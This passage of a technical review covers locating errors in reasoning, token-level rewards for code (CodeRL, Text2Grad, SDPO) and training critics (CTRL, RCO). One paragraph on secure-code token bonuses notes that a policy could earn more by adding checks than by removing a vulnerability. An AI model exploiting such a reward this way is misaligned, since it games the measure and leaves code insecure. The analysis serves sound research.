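2. There are 6 more girls, so there are 15 + 6 = 21 girls.
3. That leaves 30 − 21 = 9 boys.
4. Check: 21 − 9 = 6, as the problem requires.

The right answer is 12 boys. The error begins in step 2, which should have added 3, half of the difference, but it becomes visible in step 4, where the subtraction is wrong because 21 − 9 is 12. The addition in step 2 is correct and its wording follows the problem, so a judge that checks the steps in order may accept steps 2 and 3 and blame step 4. Correcting the subtraction in step 4 would not correct the answer.

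Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a method called PRO to address this gap. A model judges whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can safely build on it. An ordinary forward check stops at the first step that fails the first test. PRO also flags a step that passes the first test but fails the second, and re-examines it in smaller pieces before deciding.

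Suppose the judge accepts steps 2 and 3 during the forward check. That check then stops at step 4, while PRO's two-way check can stop at step 3, because the figure of 9 boys doesn't support the claim in step 4. Wang and colleagues prove that, before the re-examination, the two-way check never stops later than the forward check. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the two-way check stops for every reason the forward check does and for one more. The proof doesn't show that the error begins at the earlier stop, and in this example it doesn't begin at step 3.

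The last stage therefore looks for the source. PRO shortlists at most five suspect steps, rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency around it, and then chooses among them considering the whole solution. If it rewrites step 2 to give 18 girls, the rest can be recalculated as 12 boys and a difference of 6. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, PRO located 68% of the errors, compared with 45% without this final choice.

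How much PRO helps depends on how far errors carry through later steps. On the same grade-school solutions, it located 0 to 6 percentage points more errors than a forward check called GoV across four models, but with one of them it also rejected noticeably more correct solutions. On an addition task of adjustable length, the two methods scored about the same at the shortest setting, while PRO scored 57% and GoV 47% at the longest.

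Medical reasoning was harder for both GoV and PRO. Wang and colleagues planted an error in 225 chains of reasoning and left another 225 unchanged. PRO located 27% to 42% of the errors, beating GoV by 8 to 15 percentage points, but it also rejected more of the correct chains, by 2 to 11 points. One case concerned a ten-year-old with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 made an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 described the immune response plausibly, and step 5 mentioned "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells make insulin. GoV placed the error at step 5, and PRO placed it at step 2.

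Reading ahead can also stop a judge from objecting too early. A model sometimes takes an odd-looking detour that later proves useful, and a judge that sees only the steps so far may mistake it for an error. When Zhang and colleagues let their judge read the later steps, it blamed the wrong step in 16% of cases, down from 38%. This works for a finished solution, but a judge that guides a model while it writes has no later steps to read unless the model completes each candidate first.

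### Locating errors in programming problems

There is less evidence for code, and some of it concerns the reasoning behind a program more than the program's lines. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests. The model wrote about 17 reasoning steps per problem. When its program failed the tests, the model had to name the step where it first went wrong, and that step became the restart point for further attempts during training.

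The researchers compared the small model's choice of step with that of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the time, the small model chose the same step or an earlier one. In the other half it chose a later step, so the part to be kept still contained what Opus considered the first error. The prompt had explicitly instructed the model to name the step where the error originated, not the one where the failure becomes visible.

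The small model is scored here against the judgment of a single model, Opus, with no human labels. If Opus also tends to notice errors where they become visible rather than where they begin, the small model is less accurate than these results suggest. Opus's choices have some independent support, because they predicted which restarts were more likely to succeed. At least one of four new attempts passed in 28.7% of cases when Opus found no error in the kept part, and in 16.3% when it did.

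The small model also wrote only the step number in 98% of its replies on these problems, which left it little chance to work anything out. Judges of code give better verdicts when they reason first, and reasoning should matter even more for locating an error. This result therefore probably understates what a larger model could do if it reasoned before answering.

### Unsupported claims in prose

Prose has no numbered steps, and an error in it may be a single word. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to list every claim in a summary that its source text doesn't support. The benchmark has 1,405 summaries, and 1,121 of them contain at least one such claim. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the model reports. These are the results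 when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Even the best model missed a third of the errors, and a third of its reports were false alarms. These are 2024 models, so the figures will soon be out of date. The effect of reasoning is likely to last longer. Without reasoning, Claude found only 26% of the errors, though 78% of its reports were right.

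Models generally did worse when they were first asked whether a summary contained any error, and then asked to locate errors only if they had said yes. When the same model performed both steps, it let too many faulty summaries through at the first question. Models caught more of those summaries when they had to list every error from the start, perhaps because being asked for locations makes them read more closely than being asked for a verdict.

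The errors the models missed most often were true details that the summary added to the source, such as the name of the asteroid on which a spacecraft landed. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. It had apparently been checking the summary against its own knowledge as well as the source.

People miss such errors too. The benchmark builds on an earlier dataset in which annotators had labeled 500 of the selected summaries as consistent. In a second review, a model proposed errors and people decided which were real, finding mistakes in 128 of the 500.

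### Omissions, and faults with more than one repair

Some errors have no exact location because they consist of missing code. For example, a program that computes an average as `sum(xs) / len(xs)` crashes on an empty list because nobody wrote a check for that case, even though every token in the line is right. A judge could mark `len(xs)`, where the crash happens, or the gap above the line, where the check belongs, but neither mark covers the missing code. A judge can suggest a revision, such as "handle the empty list", without giving a position.

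Omissions are common in serious mathematics. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, found that failed proofs often lack the central idea or leave a crucial claim unproved. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error, so its annotators had to assign each omission to a step. The natural choice is the step that first relies on the missing piece, but a reader could reasonably pick the place where it should have appeared. In the student solutions, models tended to place errors involving missing or extra variables slightly too early.

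Judges also report omissions that aren't errors. In the summary test, one of the two most common kinds of false alarm came when judges flagged a detail from the source that the summary left out, although summaries are supposed to leave things out and the prompt asked only about claims the summary makes. Whether an omission is an error depends on what the text was meant to contain, which a judge has to learn from the task.

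A fault can also have several correct locations. The `gcd` function from earlier fails because its last line passes the arguments in the wrong order. The obvious repair is to swap them there, but changing the first line to `def gcd(b, a):` instead also works. Similarly, the first step of the class problem is true as written, but if it had set aside the 6 extra girls and split the remaining 24 evenly, adding 6 in the second step would have been right. A benchmark that accepts only one location would mark a judge wrong for naming the other, even if the judge's repair worked.

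In prose, the disagreement is often about boundaries. If a summary contains the phrase "record number of sales" but the source doesn't mention a record, an annotator could mark the whole phrase, the first two words or just "record". Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore had models describe each error in a sentence, and used GPT-4o to match those descriptions with the human ones. People who checked the matching found that it had about 95% precision and 92% recall. This method avoids the argument over boundaries, but makes the measurement depend on another model.

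ProcessBench leaves out solutions on which its experts couldn't agree. Even among the solutions it kept, the first three experts initially agreed on only 48% of the flawed ones in the hardest subset, compared with 80% of the correct ones. Its scores therefore don't cover errors whose location experts can't agree on, and a judge will meet many of these in ordinary work.

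## How is a critique turned into a training signal for single tokens?

Reinforcement learning can't use a critique until something converts it into numbers. Most training on code has only one number for each program. In the usual update, called a policy gradient, the policy's weights move in the direction

∇J ≈ A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the task plus all the tokens before it, and π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that token. A is the program's advantage. If A is positive, the update makes every token in the program more likely, and if A is negative, less likely. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls this mismatch between one reward and many tokens the credit-assignment bottleneck. Token-level credit assignment gives each token its own advantage:

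∇J ≈ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

In the earlier group of four `gcd` attempts, the tokens of the faulty call could then get −1 and all other tokens 0, instead of every token in a failed attempt getting −0.58.

Even with a shared advantage, comparing the attempts in a GRPO group can locate an error without a judge, because their advantages add up to zero. Suppose all four attempts begin with the same stopping case. Its tokens get +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancel out. The attempts differ only after `gcd(`, where the correct `b` gets +1.73 and the faulty `a` gets −1.73 in total.

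This works less well when attempts also differ in harmless ways. If one failed attempt writes the stopping case as `if not b`, which is equally correct, that wording gets −0.58 with nothing to offset it. Such accidents average out over many samples, so the main expected benefit of token-level credit is faster learning. It can also help when every attempt fails, because a pass-or-fail reward then gives them all zero, which makes every GRPO advantage zero. As Ouyang, Qian and colleagues note in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), code that doesn't parse gets the same zero reward as code that runs but fails every test.

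A method with token-level signals may beat one that gives every token the same reward because it assigns the same judgement more accurately to the tokens responsible, or because it adds information, such as a stronger model's opinion of the code. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that keeps the information fixed and changes only how it is distributed across tokens.

### CodeRL: token values from a test predictor

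*CodeRL* (2022) assigns values to tokens without a written critique. A program's return is −1 if it doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test and +1 if it passes them all. The method subtracts from this the return of a baseline program, which the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token.

The test predictor, a smaller network, chooses among these four outcomes. It computes a vector for each token, merges the vectors and makes one prediction. To get token values, the method skips the merging and applies the same prediction layer to each vector separately. The weight qₜ is the probability this gives to the outcome the program really had:

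Aₜ = (r − r_baseline) · qₜ

The faulty `gcd` crashes, so its return is −0.6. If the baseline program passes, the difference between their returns is −1.6. If the faulty call has a weight of 0.9 and the stopping case has a weight of 0.2, tokens in the call get −1.44 and tokens in the stopping case get −0.32. The weights are probabilities and can't be negative, so they can reduce the penalty on correct code but can't turn it into a reward.

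The paper compared several weightings on the 5,000 test problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest tasks. The policy had 770 million parameters and wrote one program per problem.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 (2.00%) |
| Same weight for every token | 81 (1.62%) |
| Weight falling steadily from first token to last | 82 (1.64%) |
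| Weights from the test predictor | 110 (2.20%) |

The three trained versions used the same returns and baseline, so they differ mainly in how they distribute weight across tokens. The predictor's weights also shrink the whole update, which might help by itself, since training with equal weights made the policy worse. But the steadily falling weights shrink the update too, and they barely helped. The predictor also adds some information, because it has learned from the outcomes of many other programs. Its advantage over equal weights was 29 problems out of 5,000.

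### Text2Grad: token rewards from a written critique

Text2Grad, the method by Wang and colleagues that labels tokens +1, 0 or −1, starts from a critique. For code, the pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the task, the program and its test result. If the program failed, GPT-4o also sees the test and the error output. It reasons about the code, writes a critique and quotes the relevant spans exactly.
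2. Software finds each quotation in the program and converts it into token labels, δₜ. Fewer than 1% of the quotations for code had no exact match.
3. Llama 3.1 8B learns to produce both the critique and the labelled spans. It then serves as the reward model, so training the policy doesn't require further calls to GPT-4o.
4. The policy, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, writes programs. The reward model labels them, and an algorithm called PPO updates the policy.

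PPO uses an additional network to predict the future reward, V, from each point in the text. The reward rₜ is δₜ plus a term that discourages the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The advantage is then

Aₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ · eₜ₊ₗ, where eₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The sum runs over the current token and all later ones, so a label also affects the tokens before it. The discount factors γ and λ are between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.95, a token 20 places before a penalised one receives about 36% of the penalty, ignoring the predictions V. Even a −1 placed exactly on the `gcd` call can therefore penalise the stopping case before it.

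Wang and colleagues compared training methods by the average share of short Python exercises the trained models solved in HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.1% |
| PPO with one score per program | 62.5% |
| PPO with labels on code blocks or statements | 60.3% |
| Text2Grad without written reasoning before the labels | 59.2% |
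| Text2Grad | 66.1% |

Labelling smaller parts of a program wasn't enough by itself to improve the policy. Training on either the block labels or the span labels made without prior reasoning left it worse than training on a single score, and worse than no further training. The full method's 3.6-point lead over ordinary PPO can't be attributed to label placement alone, because the labels also drew on more information. The PPO scoring model learned from pairs of passing and failing programs, while GPT-4o also read error messages and analysed the code. A cleaner test of placement would average Text2Grad's token labels into one score per program and train on that.

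Labelling more tokens can also make the results worse. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Text2Grad labelled about 30% of the tokens and scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. A version that labelled about 70% of the tokens, many of them function words, scored 0.196, below the 0.262 of ordinary PPO. Human feedback mapped to spans in the same way scored 0.286.

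Weighting the tokens within a span didn't help either. Giving nouns and verbs more weight lowered the score to 0.237, and giving earlier tokens more weight lowered it to 0.253. This makes sense because a critique usually applies to a whole phrase.

### What happens when the wrong span is marked?

To see how a misplaced penalty affects correct code, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens at each of two points in `gcd`. After `gcd(`, it writes the faulty `a` with probability 60% and the correct `b` with probability 40%. After `b ==`, it writes the correct `0` with probability 90% and a wrong token with probability 10%.

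The policy computes a score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. One update of size 1 adds A(1 − p) to the chosen token's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's, where p is the chosen token's probability. With A = −1 and p = 0.6, the score of `a` falls by 0.4 and the score of `b` rises by the same amount. The odds of `a` against `b` fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^−0.8, or about 0.67, so the probability of `a` falls from 60% to about 40%.

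| Penalty in a failed attempt | Faulty `a` | Correct `0` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 90% |
| −0.58 on every token | 49% | 89% |
| −1 on the faulty call only | 40% | 90% |
| −1 on the stopping case only | 60% | 88% |

The misplaced penalty makes the correct token less likely and leaves the bug untouched. The drop is small here because the policy already gave `0` a high probability. If that probability had been only 60%, the same penalty would have cut it to 40%. In a real network the two choices also share weights, so an update to one can affect the other.

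This gets worse if a judge marks the stopping case as wrong every time, because the penalties accumulate. A shared penalty on the stopping case, by contrast, cancels out when successful attempts contain the same code. Judges' errors on code are often systematic, so more samples won't necessarily remove them.

Text2Grad's reward model makes such mistakes, at least when measured against GPT-4o's labels. For code, its negative labels had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.71. So for every 100 tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor, the reward model would penalise 71, plus about 14 that GPT-4o had not marked as poor. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed token gets no signal while a wrongly marked one gets a signal in the wrong direction.

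Their results on general questions complicate this argument. The negative labels there had a precision of only 0.46, so more than half of the penalties fell on tokens GPT-4o hadn't marked as poor. The trained policy still beat ordinary PPO by 34.7 to 32.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Either many of the extra penalties were harmless, or some of the gain didn't depend on penalizing exactly the right tokens.

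### Bonuses for secure tokens

Missing code is harder to penalise because there are no tokens to mark. In one Text2Grad example, a function should check whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order. The program never tried both orders, so the reward model marked an existing loop instead.

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, treat good and bad code differently for this reason. Vulnerabilities often come from a missing check or a flaw in the program's structure, so their method spreads the penalty over the whole program. It gives bonuses only to particular tokens. A large teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, identifies the tokens that implement a security measure and judges whether the program contains a vulnerability. Each token's reward is

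rₜ = r_orig + r⁺ₜ + r⁻ₜ

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model. The bonus r⁺ₜ is 0.2 for a secure token and 0 for any other. If the program is vulnerable, r⁻ₜ is a negative total divided by the program's length. That total depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities. PPO then computes advantages from these rewards.

For example, if a vulnerable program has 100 tokens and a total penalty of −0.2, each token loses 0.002. A token in a correct bounds check still has a net gain of 0.198 after the two added terms. This protects good code inside a bad program, but ten such tokens receive 2 points in bonuses, ten times the total penalty. The policy could therefore gain more from adding security checks than from removing the vulnerability.

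Quan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The first column below gives the share of CWEval's C and C++ tasks where the code was both correct and secure. The other two give the share of code that passed security checks in two other benchmarks.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Worked examples only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
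| Examples, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Examples, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO undid part of the benefit of the worked examples, while PPO with token rewards increased it. But removing the token rewards also removes the teacher's judgement, because both r⁺ₜ and r⁻ₜ depend on it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding individual tokens from the effect of using a much larger model's judgement. Training with the teacher's assessment as one score per program would help to separate them. The CWEval scores in the table all match whole numbers of tasks out of 52, so the 7.7-point gap may amount to only four tasks.

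In one example, a function had to read an array index from a string and return −1 if the index was invalid, without stopping the program. The policy trained with ordinary PPO checked the index correctly but then ended the program with `exit()`. The policy trained with token rewards returned −1. The difference was only a few tokens, which is where local credit should help most, although a whole-program score from the same teacher might also have taught the policy to return −1.

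### Turning a general comment into token credit

All the methods so far need a separate model to assign values or mark spans. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues use the policy itself. The policy writes an answer and receives feedback in words. The same model then reads the task with the feedback added and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. It doesn't write a new answer. For any possible token v at position t, the advantage is

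Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | sₜ, f) / π(v | sₜ)]

where f is the feedback. A token that becomes less likely once the model has read the feedback gets a negative advantage, and one that becomes more likely gets a positive advantage. The method, called SDPO, trains the policy to predict without the feedback what it would predict with it.

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked to return all numbers from 1 to n and wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n." This didn't specify a line or token, but when the model reread its answer, it assigned lower probabilities at the point where the range had to change.

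For `gcd`, the comment might be "The second argument must shrink with every call." Suppose this comment lowers the model's probability of `a` after `gcd(` from 60% to 20% and raises that of `b` from 40% to 80%. The advantages are log(20/60) = −1.10 for `a` and log(80/40) = +0.69 for `b`. If the probability of the stopping case stays at 90%, its advantage is 0. Unlike a label of −1, this signal also includes the repair, because it raises the probability of `b`, which the failed attempt didn't use there.

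Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using some of each problem's tests for training and the full set for evaluation. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Their ablation comes closest to separating the effect of where feedback is applied from the effect of the information it contains. It compared three versions that used the same kind of feedback. The first assigned advantages to the 100 most likely tokens at each position, the second only to the most likely token, and the third averaged all the advantages into a single number per program. The first did best and the third worst, so finer placement helped. But even the third clearly beat GRPO, which means the feedback was useful without any token-level placement.

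The source of the feedback mattered too. These are the accuracies after up to 60 training steps:

| What the model read before rescoring its answer | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| One of its own correct solutions, if it had found one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus its original attempt | 44.5% |

With only test output as feedback, SDPO did no better than GRPO did by the end of its longer run. Much of SDPO's lead therefore depended on combining the test output with a correct solution, which also makes errors easier to locate. Including the model's original attempt in the feedback made the model more likely to repeat it.

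The model can learn from feedback on a problem it can't yet solve. On 15 of 19 hard problems, it never produced a correct answer after reading feedback once. Yet with repeated SDPO updates on the nine hardest problems, it had a 53.2% chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model.

### How far can the policy interpret its own feedback?

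SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret a comment and connect it to the right tokens. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the training never directly improves this ability. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

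The model that rereads the answer also has to change slowly, if at all. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest policy to reread answers without any restraint, training eventually became unstable and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Using the original model instead gave 48.8%, and using a slowly updated copy gave 49.3%.

A false critique could still mislead the model. If a judge wrongly blames the stopping case, the critique might lower the model's probability for the correct `0` from 90% to 60%, giving that token an advantage of −0.41. If the critique barely changes the probability, the advantage stays near zero. In both cases, SDPO would penalize the correct token less than a fixed label of −1 would, but the coding experiments used test output and the model's own solutions, not critiques from a judge. Caution is warranted because misleading comments in code made GPT-4o reject many more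 correct programs.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the policy revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to produce similar answers on the first attempt. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model uses the judge's feedback to predict each next token. The judge doesn't have to reveal its own token probabilities or share the policy's vocabulary, so a developer could use a commercial model that returns only text as the judge.

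SDPO can also miss the cause of an error, because it compares the predictions at each position but ignores how choosing one token changes what the policy will face later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can lead to a worse policy, using a two-step problem in which training never moves from its starting point and the expected reward stays at 1/3. The first choice gets no credit because its effect appears only at the second step. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding the missing term to SDPO and found no measurable gain that justified the extra complexity. The problem may matter more in long programs, where an early design decision can look harmless until code written much later depends on it.

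## How are critics trained to write useful revision suggestions?

A critique can also be given as text to the generator, the model that writes the program, without being converted into token rewards. The generator first writes a draft. A critic reads the task and the draft and writes a critique, and the generator then uses all three to write a revision. The critique can be a plain revision suggestion because the generator determines what to change.

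Training a critic for this loop requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. One way is to give each critique to the generator and test the revised program. People could rate the critiques instead, but that is slow and doesn't measure whether a critique helps the generator improve the program.

Let x be the task, y₀ the draft, c the critique and y₁ the revision. Q is the critic, with weights θ, and π is the generator. R(y₁) is 1 if the revision passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Training changes θ to maximise the expected correctness of the revision:

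J(θ) = E[R(y₁)], with c sampled from Q_θ(· | x, y₀) and y₁ from π(· | x, y₀, c)

A critique's value is the probability that the generator gets the program right after reading it. If "Make sure the second argument shrinks with every call" leads to a working `gcd` in 7 of 10 revisions, its value is about 0.7.

How much a critique helps depends on the reviser, the model that rewrites the text, as well as on the critique itself. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave smaller and larger revisers the same critiques of the same texts. The larger revisers improved the texts by 0.3 to 0.6 points more on a ten-point scale. Using a larger critic with the same reviser added at most 0.15 points.

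### When does revising make things worse?

A revision can break a correct program as well as repair a wrong one. Suppose a share p of the drafts is correct, and that revision fixes a share r of the wrong drafts and breaks a share h of the correct ones. The share that is correct afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

If revision fixes r = 30% of wrong drafts and breaks h = 10% of correct ones, a generator that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 54% + 12% = 66%. One that starts at 90% falls to 81% + 3% = 84%, because it has few wrong drafts to fix and many correct ones to break. Accuracy doesn't change when the starting accuracy p equals r/(r + h), which is 75% here.

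*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out how accuracy changes over many rounds. If r and h stay the same, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side, and each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap, here 40%.

| Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
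| 90% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 75% |

Yang and colleagues measured r and h in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted the measured accuracy well across eight models and eight datasets. Those tests had no separate critic, and the prompt just asked the question again. The predictions may be less accurate for a loop with a critic, since the drafts that stay wrong after several rounds are probably the hardest to fix.

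The share of wrong answers corrected, r, varies widely with the method. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four models initially gave 393 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The paper's method corrected 38.7% of them, while two simpler forms of self-criticism corrected 17.3% and 10.2%.

If the generator revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, the critic's verdicts affect both h, the share of correct drafts that revision breaks, and r, the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Suppose the critic rejects 20% of the correct drafts and half of those revisions break the program. Then h is 10%. If the critic also rejects 75% of the wrong drafts and the generator repairs 40% of those, r is 30%. With perfect verdicts, h would be zero and further rounds of revision could not lower accuracy.

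### CTRL: rewarding critiques with test results

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained with a method called CTRL. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The generator's weights stayed frozen, so training could improve the revisions only by improving the critiques. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict.

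The untrained model was a poor critic of its own work. On CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, 7.88% of its drafts passed, and one round of self-criticism raised this to only 8.36%. Showing it the test results first raised the figure to 11.76%. Passing the raw test results straight to the generator gave 8.97%. The model could therefore write useful critiques once it knew how the program had failed, and the first training stage builds on this:

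1. The generator writes a draft, and software runs it on the tests.
2. The result becomes a hint. For a partial failure, the hint gives an input with the expected and the actual output. For a crash, it gives the error and the code that raised it. If every test fails, it recommends asking for a fresh start, and if every test passes, it recommends brief praise.
3. The model writes a critique with the help of the hint, and a filter removes critiques that mention the hint.
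4. The critic learns to write the same critiques from the task and the draft alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 18,820 programming problems. The critic writes eight critiques of each draft, the generator writes one revision for each critique, and each critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes all the tests. GRPO then compares the eight critiques, as it did the attempts at `gcd`. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its predictions of future reward were too unstable to use.

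After training, the critic works without test results. The table shows the results of one round of revision on CodeContests, with fixed and broken drafts given as percentages of all drafts.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL, both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
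| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |

The first stage produced a critic that fixed more drafts but also broke more, with no net gain. However, this stage improved the critic's verdicts, raising a combined F1 score for passing and failing programs from 61 to 69. The second stage left that score at 69 and cut the number of broken drafts by almost three quarters, so it probably improved the advice more than the verdicts. CTRL fixed slightly fewer drafts than GPT-4o did as a critic, so its lead in this round came entirely from breaking fewer.

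Xie and colleagues report relative gains of up to 106.1%. The largest was on CodeContests, where the pass rate rose from 7.88% to 16.24%, or 8.4 percentage points, after five rounds. With GPT-4o as the generator, the same critic raised the pass rate from 20.61% to 25.45%, which shows that a critic can help a stronger model than the one it trained with. The gains were smaller on easier problems. With the original generator, five rounds raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises.

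### How CTRL limits the damage from repeated revision

CTRL's loop stops when the critic judges the program correct, which protects a working program from further changes. Reinforcement learning also includes drafts that already pass, and a critique of one is rewarded only if the revision still passes, so training discourages needless changes.

Xie and colleagues' results show the effect when converted into r and h. These figures compare the first draft with the program after five rounds, always with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator.

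| Problems | Critic | Wrong drafts fixed (r) | Correct drafts broken (h) | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Untrained | 4% | 31% | 7.9% → 9.2% |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o | 8% | 31% | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| CodeContests | CTRL | 10% | 11% | 7.9% → 16.2% |
| MBPP+ | Untrained | 17% | 7% | 77.8% → 76.0% |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o | 20% | 10% | 77.8% → 74.6% |
| MBPP+ | CTRL | 15% | 3% | 77.8% → 78.7% |

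On CodeContests, even a critic that broke almost a third of the correct drafts raised overall accuracy, because so few drafts were correct. On MBPP+, GPT-4o fixed the largest share of wrong drafts but still lowered the generator's accuracy. Its break-even point, the starting accuracy above which its critiques break more drafts than they fix, was about 67%, and the generator started above that. CTRL fixed a smaller share of wrong drafts but broke so few correct ones that its break-even point was about 83%.

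### Why the verdict needs its own reward

A critic rewarded only when the revised answer is correct can still be poor at judging whether an answer is right. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a critic trained this way with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics became too cautious. Its critiques protected correct answers but helped fix few additional wrong ones.

Rewarding the critic for the improvement over the draft produced the same caution. This makes sense because the draft's score is fixed before the critic writes, so subtracting it lowers the reward for every critique of that draft by the same amount and doesn't change which critique is best.

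A different reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but also made too many right ones wrong. With each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and got worse on the other.

Xi and colleagues address this problem by training the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second also rewards successful revisions and limits how far the critic can drift from the first-stage model. This improved both the verdicts and the revisions. *RefCritic* (2025) likewise combines rewards for accurate verdicts and successful revisions. CTRL's reinforcement learning has no separate reward for verdicts, but the critic had already learned to give them from the test-based hints in the first stage.

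### Rewarding critiques without tests

Dialogue and summaries have no test suite, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* uses a judge's preferences to score the revisions. The generator writes five revisions for each of four critiques. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the draft in both orders, which gives ten comparisons per critique. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The critique's utility (CU) is the average of these ten scores.

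The method, called RCO, trains the critic to satisfy

log [Q_θ(c | x, y₀) / Q₀(c | x, y₀)] = CU(c)/β − log Z

Here Q₀ is the critic before training, β controls how strongly utility affects the probabilities, and Z makes them add up to 1. If one critique has a utility of 0.9, another has 0.5, and β is 1, the formula multiplies the ratio of the first critique's probability to the second's by about 1.5. The formula takes into account how much better one critique is than another, which a simple ranking would not.

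The main comparison is with DPCO, which trains the critic on the same judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B as the critic. The first column gives GPT-4's comparison of the revisions with the drafts, and the other two give accuracy on Python exercises and grade-school mathematics.

| Feedback for the revision | Average utility | MBPP | GSM8K |
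|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no revision | – | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| Revision without a critique | 72.6 | 37.2% | 54.4% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 39.3% | 58.1% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques (DPCO) | 72.9 | 39.0% | 60.8% |
| Critic trained on preferred revisions (RCO) | 84.3 | 41.1% | 71.0% |

Scoring the revisions worked better than scoring the critiques. But utility overstates how much a critique helps, since revisions written without any critique already scored 72.6. On the code part of the preference test, RCO's utility was 78.3, but its critiques raised the share of correct MBPP programs by only about five points. These results can differ because a judge can prefer a revised program that still fails its tests.

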